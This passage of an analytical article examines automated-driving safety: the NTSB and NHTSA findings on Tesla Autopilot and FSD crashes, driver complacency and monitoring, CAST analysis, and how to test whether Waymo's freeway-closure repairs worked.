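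The NTSB asked such questions after the crash in Tempe and after one in Las Vegas involving an automated shuttle on its first day with passengers. In the Las Vegas investigation, it looked at how the test was designed and approved, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

### Why people stop watching

Automation complacency, the loss of attention that Uber had failed to guard against in Tempe, grows as people come to trust a machine. The trust is often reasonable, because watching takes effort and nearly always reveals nothing wrong. But it means that better software can make a supervised car more dangerous. If the software makes $e$ dangerous errors per kilometre and the driver catches a share $c$ of them, then

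$$\text{uncaught errors per kilometre} = e\,(1 - c)$$

Suppose an early version makes an error every 100 kilometres and its attentive driver catches 99% of them. One error gets through every 10,000 kilometres. A later version makes an error every 1,000 kilometres, but its driver has relaxed and catches 80%. One error now gets through every 5,000 kilometres, so uncaught errors are twice as frequent even though the software makes a tenth as many errors.

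Even a willing driver needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. Most of these experiments measured the response to a request from the car. If the car makes an error without alerting the driver, the driver first has to notice the error.

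Drivers on real roads sometimes go minutes without touching the steering wheel. In January 2018, a Tesla hit a fire truck in Culver City, California, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. According to Consumer Reports, the driver had not touched the wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board noted coffee, a bagel and the radio among his distractions.

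### Mountain View, 23 March 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, a software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Where an exit lane splits off to the left, painted lines mark a triangle of road, called a gore, that is closed to traffic and ends at a concrete barrier. The car steered into the gore and hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier. The driver died in hospital. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds from the car's data.

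| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Car follows another at 64 to 66 mph, with its cruising speed set to 75 |
| 5.9 | Autopilot steers left towards the gore, 560 feet (171 metres) from the cushion |
| 3.9 | Car is inside the gore, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and accelerates from 61.9 mph |
| 0 | Car hits the cushion at 70.8 mph |

The car gave no alert, and the driver neither braked nor steered away.

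GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* describes how the car lost the lane lines and began following other lines to the left. By about 3.5 seconds before impact, it was tracking the lines on both sides of the gore, apparently treating the gore as a lane. The line between the gore and the car's own lane was worn, while the one on the far side was easy to see. The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations in the software that processed the camera images. This technical explanation is incomplete because the findings do not specify whether those limitations came from the data, the training or hand-written code.

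The acceleration was normal behaviour for cruise control that no longer detects a car in front. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking did nothing because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles, and NHTSA did not require them to detect crash cushions.

By a rough estimate from the logged speeds, the driver had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to avoid the crash. This assumes, as for Tempe, that the car could brake at 7 metres per second squared. The driver therefore had nearly four seconds after the steering error to notice it and react. Correcting the steering would probably have worked even later.

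The driver had reacted faster on two earlier occasions. The car's data show similar movements to the left on 27 February and 19 March, apparently near the same gore. Both times he steered back within two seconds, with his hands on the wheel. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

On the day of the crash he was probably playing a game on his phone. The phone's logs show a strategy game open in the foreground, transferring an average of 204 kilobytes a minute during the last 11.5 minutes, which is typical of online play. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone. They also show the game in use on all four previous mornings that week, including 19 March, when he caught the error. He may have learned from that week that he could play and still react in time.

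Autopilot judged whether the driver was attentive by detecting small turning forces on the wheel. This is a poor measure, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without turning it, or turn it while looking at a phone. The system was also slow. On that road and at that speed, it would show a visual warning only after three minutes without detecting any force. It would sound a first alert 15 seconds later and a second 10 seconds after that, then begin to stop the car after another 5 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about six kilometres in those three and a half minutes. The system detected no force in the last six seconds before the crash, far short of the three minutes needed to trigger the first warning.

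Autopilot detected no force on the steering wheel for 34.4% of the time it was active on that trip. During its final 19 minutes of use, it gave two visual warnings, one followed by a sound. The driver evidently responded to the warnings, but they did not keep him watching the road.

### Where drivers could use Autopilot

Tesla told owners that Autopilot's steering function was for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. But the software let drivers turn it on wherever the system could detect lane markings. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, and drivers had to remember and apply them.

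A software limit on road types would probably not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because Highway 101 had a divider and no cross traffic. A limit based on faded markings might have, if the software could recognise them. The argument for limits by road type is stronger for crashes like the fatal one in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla on a highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning lorry.

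Unlike in Tempe, NTSB's probable cause for the Mountain View crash included the software's error as well as the driver's. NTSB found that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of system limitations, and that the driver did not respond because he was probably distracted by the game and relied too much on Autopilot. It named the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. NTSB did not explain why its findings for the two crashes differed, but the Tesla was a production car sold to the public, and nobody had hired its driver to watch for failures.

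### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

One crash cannot show whether inattention is common, so NHTSA studied many. It opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and later upgraded it to EA22002. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. The agency examined 446 in detail, using video and vehicle data where available. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and, for some crashes, video and logs.

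| How NHTSA sorted the crashes | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Crash involved FSD Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: not enough information | 131 | 4 |
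| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |

NHTSA excluded 377 crashes, or 39%. Anyone who quotes 956 as the number of crashes that Autopilot caused is therefore far off.

The frontal crashes are the most informative about supervision. In 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and for at least ten in 19 of those. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. Across 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake until the last second, if at all, and 78% did not steer until then. Most of these drivers had time to respond, and they had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention.

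The sample includes only crashes, where supervision had already failed, so these percentages do not measure how often drivers stop watching. A driver who notices a stopped fire truck and brakes in time is not counted. The figures show that supervision seldom failed for lack of time.

Supervision failed in a different way when drivers switched off the steering assistance by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled it but left the cruise control on. A driver who missed the change might have thought the car was still steering while it drifted out of its lane. In the detailed sample, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds. A clear signal that the steering assistance is off would help these drivers more than an instruction to pay attention.

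NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' driver assistance and called Tesla "an industry outlier" because Autopilot combined a weak check on drivers' attention with few limits on use. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" might also encourage drivers to trust the system too much.

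NHTSA ended its investigation in April 2024, concluding that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla had already recalled the cars in December 2023, after discussions with the agency. Tesla accepted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked (The Washington Times, 2024).

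### The inquiries into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver assistance system. The agency's investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation and may progress to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA can open either one without having found a defect. When it ended an inquiry into unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low, it noted that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

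| | Reduced visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Engineering analysis, opened March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation, opened October 2025 |
| Vehicles | About 3.2 million | About 2.9 million |
| Evidence at opening | 9 crashes, 1 of them fatal | 58 reports, including 14 crashes, none fatal |
| Suspected fault | Software does not detect that its cameras are impaired, or warns too late | Car runs red lights or enters oncoming lanes |

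NHTSA does not appear to have published a defect finding in either inquiry by early December 2026.

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can blind. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The agency concludes only that the data "raise concerns" about how FSD detects poor visibility and warns drivers. It also thinks that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla described limitations in its own data and labelling.

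The fatal crash happened in Arizona in November 2023. A Tesla using FSD hit a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car to help direct traffic around an earlier accident in sun glare. Tesla settled her daughter's lawsuit on undisclosed terms, according to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Tesla has answered the concerns partly by describing improvements. It told NHTSA that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also presented a new way of processing camera data that it said eliminated the effect of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this method or in which cars.

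In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA wrote that drivers may have been unaware that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked Tesla to explain 15 public statements. In one, an owner had asked about texting while using FSD, and chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August.

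Most of the evidence on traffic violations consists of allegations. Of the 58 reports in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), 44 were complaints to the agency. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with it. The agency wrote that the driver remains "fully responsible at all times", but it is also investigating whether some manoeuvres are too sudden for a driver to supervise. For example, if a car waiting at a red light sets off before the light changes, the driver may have only a second or two before it is in the junction.

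By January 2026 NHTSA had received 62 complaints, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Gets 5-Week Extension in Probe of Full Self-Driving Traffic Violations* (2026). Tesla said that receiving three large information requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome". Tesla told NHTSA (2026) that it had 8,313 records left to check by hand and could process about 300 a day. The agency granted extensions in January and twice in March.

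*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths in November and notes that the federal records were redacted. In New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was on, but this does not establish why the car failed to stop.

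A Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a resident, and the driver told sheriff's deputies that driver assistance was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB later found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported.

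### Using CAST to look beyond the chain of events

The Mountain View crash can be told as a chain: the lane line was worn, the software followed the wrong line, the driver did not look up, and the car hit a barrier. A chain shows what happened in order, but it can make the last person in it look like the cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to find out why the safeguards around an accident were too weak. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the method into five parts:

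1. Collect the facts, and define the hazard and the safety rules that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they get.
3. For each controller, work out what it should have done, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or changes that eroded safety.
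5. Recommend improvements and check later whether they work.

NTSB did not use CAST at Mountain View, but its findings supply much of what the third part needs.

| Controller | Responsibility | What happened | Weakness in feedback or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Correct Autopilot's errors | Did not react | No alert when the car entered the gore |
| Driver monitoring | Detect inattention | Gave no warning in the last six seconds | Measured force on the wheel, with a three-minute delay |
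| Tesla | Make supervision workable | Left drivers to judge where Autopilot was suitable | Warnings in place of software limits |
| NHTSA | Ensure that cars have adequate safeguards | Set no standard for driver monitoring | Largely waited for problems to occur |
| Apple, the driver's employer | Set rules for work phones | Had no policy on phone use while driving | No check on use at the wheel |
| Highway patrol and state road agency | Keep the crash cushion working | Left it broken for 11 days | Patrol did not report the damage |

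The damaged crash cushion in the last row is easy to overlook when the chain starts with the software. A Toyota had hit the cushion on 12 March at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The highway patrol did not tell the road agency, whose workers discovered the damage eight days later and had not scheduled a replacement by the time of the Tesla crash. A repair would not have prevented that crash, but NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

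CAST also draws attention to warnings that never led to action. In 2017, NTSB recommended that Tesla limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and find a better way to detect inattentive drivers. Three years later, it classed Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. NTSB can only recommend changes. NHTSA can order a recall, but it had not thoroughly investigated how drivers misused Autopilot.

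The driver's corrections were another possible warning. He had corrected the same error at least twice in a month, and the car had recorded the corrections. An analyst using CAST would ask whether Tesla had any process for spotting repeated corrections in one place. With such a process, the company could have switched Autopilot off there or warned other drivers.

CAST does not show which of these weaknesses the crash would not have happened without. An investigator still needs the but-for test to identify them, especially as CAST's table can grow almost indefinitely, to include whoever designed the junction and whoever approved the phone game. It is unclear whether the policy Apple lacked would have prevented the crash, because California law already banned drivers from holding and using a phone.

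### Is an attentive driver a reasonable safeguard?

The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* quotes Tesla as saying after the Mountain View crash that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was if the driver was not paying attention. Tesla was roughly right that the crash required an inattentive driver, since an attentive one would have had time to steer back, but it also required Autopilot's steering.

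There is a serious case for holding the driver responsible. He was the only person who could see the road, the car reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel each time he turned Autopilot on, and he knew it made mistakes at this spot. No monitoring system catches every distracted driver. If drivers expect the manufacturer to take the blame, some may watch the road less.

The opposing view is that engineers should treat inattention as a condition of use, like rain or worn brake pads, because they know in advance that some drivers will stop watching. One design change can reach millions of cars without relying on a warning to work on every driver on every trip. NHTSA's comparison suggests that alternatives were practical, since other companies already sold systems that made it easier for drivers to stay involved.

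Tesla's publicity weakens the first argument. EnergyCapital HTX's *US safety agency pressures Texas-based Tesla over full self-driving claims, crash concerns* reported that NHTSA had emailed Tesla to say its public statements conflicted with its owner's manuals, which require supervision. Tesla can hardly rely on attentive drivers as its main safeguard while its chief executive says they may sometimes text.

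The two sides are partly answering different questions. A court may need to know whether the driver broke a duty, which he could have done even if the design was poor. An engineer needs to know what would prevent the next crash. Telling drivers to pay attention had already been tried, so treating inattention as a design condition is much more useful to the engineer.

It is less clear how many crashes a better design would prevent. NHTSA compared the companies' designs and the circumstances of crashes, but did not calculate comparable crash rates. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The missing data also make it hard to test Tesla's claim that FSD is much safer than human driving. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) called that claim misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. To measure the effect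 of monitoring, researchers would need total crashes per mile for similar cars with weak and strict attention checks, driven on similar roads.

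## Judging whether a repair removed the cause

A repaired car can pass every test based on the original incidents and still have the fault that caused them. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a lane that road workers have closed with cones, because its perception system rarely recognises cones at night. Engineers could mark that closure on the map, stop sending cars down that road after dark, or retrain the model on recordings of the event. Each change might keep the car out of that lane. Only the retraining could help at a closure on another road, and only if the model learned what cones look like at night rather than the look of that stretch of road.

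A repair can also remove one cause and leave another. If the car sometimes misses cones, and sometimes sees them but drives between them to avoid a stopped truck, better recognition will prevent only some of its entries into coned-off areas. The number of incidents will fall, and engineers who watch only that number may conclude that they have fixed the whole problem.

### Four checks on a repair

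Engineers start by replaying the original events on the repaired software. A pass means little unless the old software reliably fails the same replay. If the old version enters the closed lane in 19 of 20 runs and the new one in none, the change made a difference. If the old version enters in only 10% of runs, it has a 12% chance of staying out of the lane in all 20. The two versions should also differ only in the repair, or the result will be as hard to interpret as Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash.

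The car then has to handle **varied and unseen versions** of the event. For a lane closure, engineers can change the cone spacing, knock some cones over, hide the warning sign behind a lorry, or put another car in the closed lane for the robotaxi to follow. Five cone layouts, four light levels, three speeds and four traffic arrangements make 240 scenes. Some test closures should stay hidden from the engineers building the repair until the end. A car that handles all ten recorded events but only 70 of 100 unseen closures has mostly learned the recorded events.

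The next step is **looking for new faults**. Regression tests check that a system can still do what it could do before a change. A repair that makes a car more sensitive to cones may also make it brake for a cone that fell off a truck onto an open freeway. Suppose a repair cuts the share of closures that cars enter from 4% to 1%, but raises needless slowdowns from 1 to 3 per 100,000 stretches of open road. If cars pass 1,000 open stretches for every closure, then over 1,000 closures the repair prevents 30 entries and adds 20 needless slowdowns. That may well be a good trade, but engineers who tested only closures would miss the added slowdowns.

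The last check is a **gradual release**, in which a few cars get the repair first and engineers watch for recurrences. Each stage has to last long enough for the cars to meet the hazard. If 100 cars together meet 20 closures in a week and still enter 2% of them, there is a 67% chance of seeing no entries that week. Waymo installed its school-bus update in steps over 12 days, and violations continued afterwards.

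### Freeway closures in Phoenix and San Francisco

Waymo's repairs to its freeway driving in 2026 show how hard these checks are to pass. The company began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, as Knutsson notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, which included better awareness of closures and response to them.

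On 18 May, seven cars already on the freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from their own. A test of the April measures that used only closed ramps would have missed this. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a human.

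According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. For Phoenix, the filing mentions only failed recognition. For the Bay Area, it names both faults but doesn't specify how many of the seven entries each one explains, and the field for the cause is blank.

Engineers with the logs could use two counterfactual replays to test the car's priorities and its failure to recognise the closure separately. In the first, they would add the closure to the car's object list. If the car still drove between the cones, its priorities were enough to cause the entry. In the second, they would leave the car's perception unchanged and remove the other hazard. If the car still entered, failed recognition was enough. If it entered in both replays, repairing either fault alone would not have kept it out.

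Waymo's remedy addressed both. According to the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in that situation. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an incident that may explain this addition, in which police chased a Waymo car through a construction zone in May with a couple on board. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote assistance do more if a car entered one.

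Most of the software changes depend on the car recognising a closure, so if recognition fails, they will probably fail too. The car can't give a closure the right priority if it hasn't detected it, and it slows down only after detecting that it may be in one. The operational changes don't depend on what the car detects, but those that keep cars away from a closure require Waymo to know about it beforehand.

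Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and finished the installation on 29 June. The filing includes neither test results nor the number of closures the repaired cars had encountered.

### The entries in October and November

Waymo's second freeway recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. Rivers reports that the filing lists eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo had therefore attempted three repairs, and cars entered closed lanes after each one.

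| Repair | What Waymo changed | Next recorded entries |
|---|---|---|
| April | Operational measures, including better awareness of closures | Seven cars on 18 May |
| June | Recognition, priorities and speed, plus operational measures | Eight entries from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November | Update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" | Three cars on 9 November |

The wording of the November update, which Wilkins quotes, suggests that Waymo was trying more to keep cars away from closures than to improve how they behave there. It's unclear whether the three cars that entered on 9 November had already received the update.

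California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, intervened two days later. It cited an incident on 5 November in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These were evidently not the three cars of 9 November. The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November on Interstate 280, where police were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and officers then closed the gap, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

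The June remedy might not have helped on Interstate 280 even if it had worked perfectly. Waymo had improved the response to emergency vehicles for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone, but a car may not detect one when police are holding traffic on an open freeway.

The DMV concluded that the hazard had persisted despite Waymo's corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its freeway ban took effect on 11 November and applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That description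 is hard to accept after two dozen recorded entries in seven months, although the cars may have passed far more closures correctly.

Waymo filed the freeway recall on 19 November, together with a second recall over manual traffic control, in which a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, in the collision behind the second recall, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's history when it changed her label.

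Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Replaying the collision would show only whether the car now waits in that case. Engineers would also need to test the car with the officer hidden from view for one, five and twenty seconds, behind a bus and behind a pedestrian. Then they should have the officer leave for good, because a car that keeps following the last instruction indefinitely could block the junction.

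The freeway recall had no such remedy. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on one and had so far only kept its cars off freeways. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before it reopens freeways to the cars, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter notes that the DMV has given no timeline.

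### Possible explanations for the recurrence

According to the public record, all the cars in the June recall had the new software by 29 June, so the October entries can't have come from recalled cars still waiting for it. Several other explanations for the entries remain possible.

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars still fail to recognise some closures | Most of the June changes depended on recognition | Object lists from the moments before each entry |
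| Cars still rank another hazard above a closure | The June filing named this fault | Logs that show a detected closure and a path into it |
| Sixth-generation cars have a fault of their own | The November recall added them | Entries per closure met, for each generation |
| A later release undid the repair | Three months passed before the first recorded recurrence | The May events, replayed on October's software |
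| Waymo did not know about some closures | The update of 6 November aimed to reduce exposure | A comparison of the closures entered with Waymo's own list |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The last can't fully explain the entries, because a car that arrives at an unlisted closure should still recognise the cones. More freeway driving could explain a higher number of entries, but not why any car entered at all.

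Failed recognition seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence is thin. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The article credits the phrase to the DMV but links it to Waymo's recall filing. The phrase puts recognition first and doesn't mention competing hazards. But it could also describe a car that recognised the closure too late, or one that recognised it and went in anyway.

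### How much a quiet period proves

The filings contain no entries for the 14 weeks from 25 June, when Waymo returned to freeways, to 1 October. During the summer, this gap could easily have looked like proof that the repair had worked.

If a car has the same chance $p$ of entering each closure it meets, and the closures are independent, the chance of no entries in $n$ closures is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

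$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 closures without an entry, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 such closures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. A single entry raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

Miles are a poor substitute for closures in this formula. Suppose a fleet drives a million freeway miles without entering a closed lane. It might have met 50 closures on the way, or only five because the company steered its cars away from the other 45.

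| | Closures met | Upper bound per million miles | Upper bound per closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routes | 50 | 3 entries | 6% |
| Routes that avoid most closures | 5 | 3 entries | 45% |

The 45% comes from the exact formula because $3/n$ is too rough with only five closures. The figure per mile is the same in both rows, and it fairly describes the whole service as long as the company keeps avoiding closures equally well. But it doesn't measure the software separately. In the second row, the software could be almost as likely to enter a closed lane as to stay out of it, and the company would find out only when its list of closures was wrong.

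Waymo made this kind of change in June, when it improved both the software and its procedures for avoiding planned closures. The procedures should have reduced the number of closures the cars met, which makes 14 quiet weeks weaker evidence about the software. Those weeks would have been weak evidence anyway, because the public had been riding on freeways for about five months, with no repair, before the first dated entry in April (though the June filing also mentions unspecified "other events").

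The closures also have to be independent. Seven cars entered closed lanes in one area on 18 May, and if they all met the same row of cones with the same software, they count as closer to one failure than seven. Likewise, 300 cars that pass the same ten closures correctly may provide only ten independent observations, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 26%.

Comparing the 13 entries dated in April and May with the 11 in October and November doesn't show whether the June repair worked because, as with the school buses, we also need to know how often the cars met the hazard. If the cars met 200 closures in spring and 2,000 in autumn, the rate per closure fell by more than 90%. If they met equal numbers, it hardly changed. Waymo could settle this by publishing how many closures its cars met in each period, and how many of those they met only because its own list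 was incomplete.

While the driverless cars stay off freeways, they meet no freeway closures, so another year without a car entering one would not show whether the software was fixed. Waymo's test drives can include real closures, but the specialist has to wait until the car has committed to entering or avoiding the closure before taking over. If the specialist takes over earlier, engineers have to replay the event to find out what the car would have done. Simulation can add thousands of closures, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to simulated closures, and software trained in a simulator can learn behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors.

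The statistics don't determine what rate is acceptable. Even with an upper bound of 1%, a fleet that encounters 50 closures a day could enter one every two days on average.

### Waymo's overall crash rate

By contrast, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported Waymo's analysis of its general safety record over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and, according to Potter, 95% fewer serious crashes.

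That record is consistent with an unrepaired fault. Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080 such crashes, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. The 13 entries of April and May fall within the period. Even if each had carried a one in twenty chance of injuring someone, together they would have added less than one expected injury crash to the 194, and the reduction would still round to 82%. According to Waymo, the 11 entries in autumn caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in such a comparison.

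One objection to the comparison is that Waymo chose which human drivers to count as comparable. That choice deserves checking, but the estimated human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

A better objection is that the average mostly describes city driving. Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about seven months of the period, with two interruptions. By November it ran them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A poor freeway record could therefore have little effect on the average. Waymo would need to compare its cars' freeway record with that of human drivers on the same freeways, and even that would not show how its cars behave at closures.

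Defenders of Waymo can argue that if its cars are much safer than human drivers, banning them from freeways moves passengers into more dangerous cars. They can also point out that people drive into closed lanes too. The first argument has some force, and it is a good reason to let Waymo's cars stay on city streets, as California has done. On freeways, though, it depends on a freeway crash rate, which the 82% figure does not provide. Testing the second argument would require the number of human drivers who enter each closure, which neither Waymo nor the DMV has given alongside its own figures. Waymo's cars also share software, so one mistake can recur across the fleet, as it did with seven cars on 18 May.

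The average also combines risks to different people. Passengers and other drivers gain most from a lower crash rate, but a car that enters a closed lane endangers the road crew working there. Such a fault can be worth fixing even when the total number of injuries is low.
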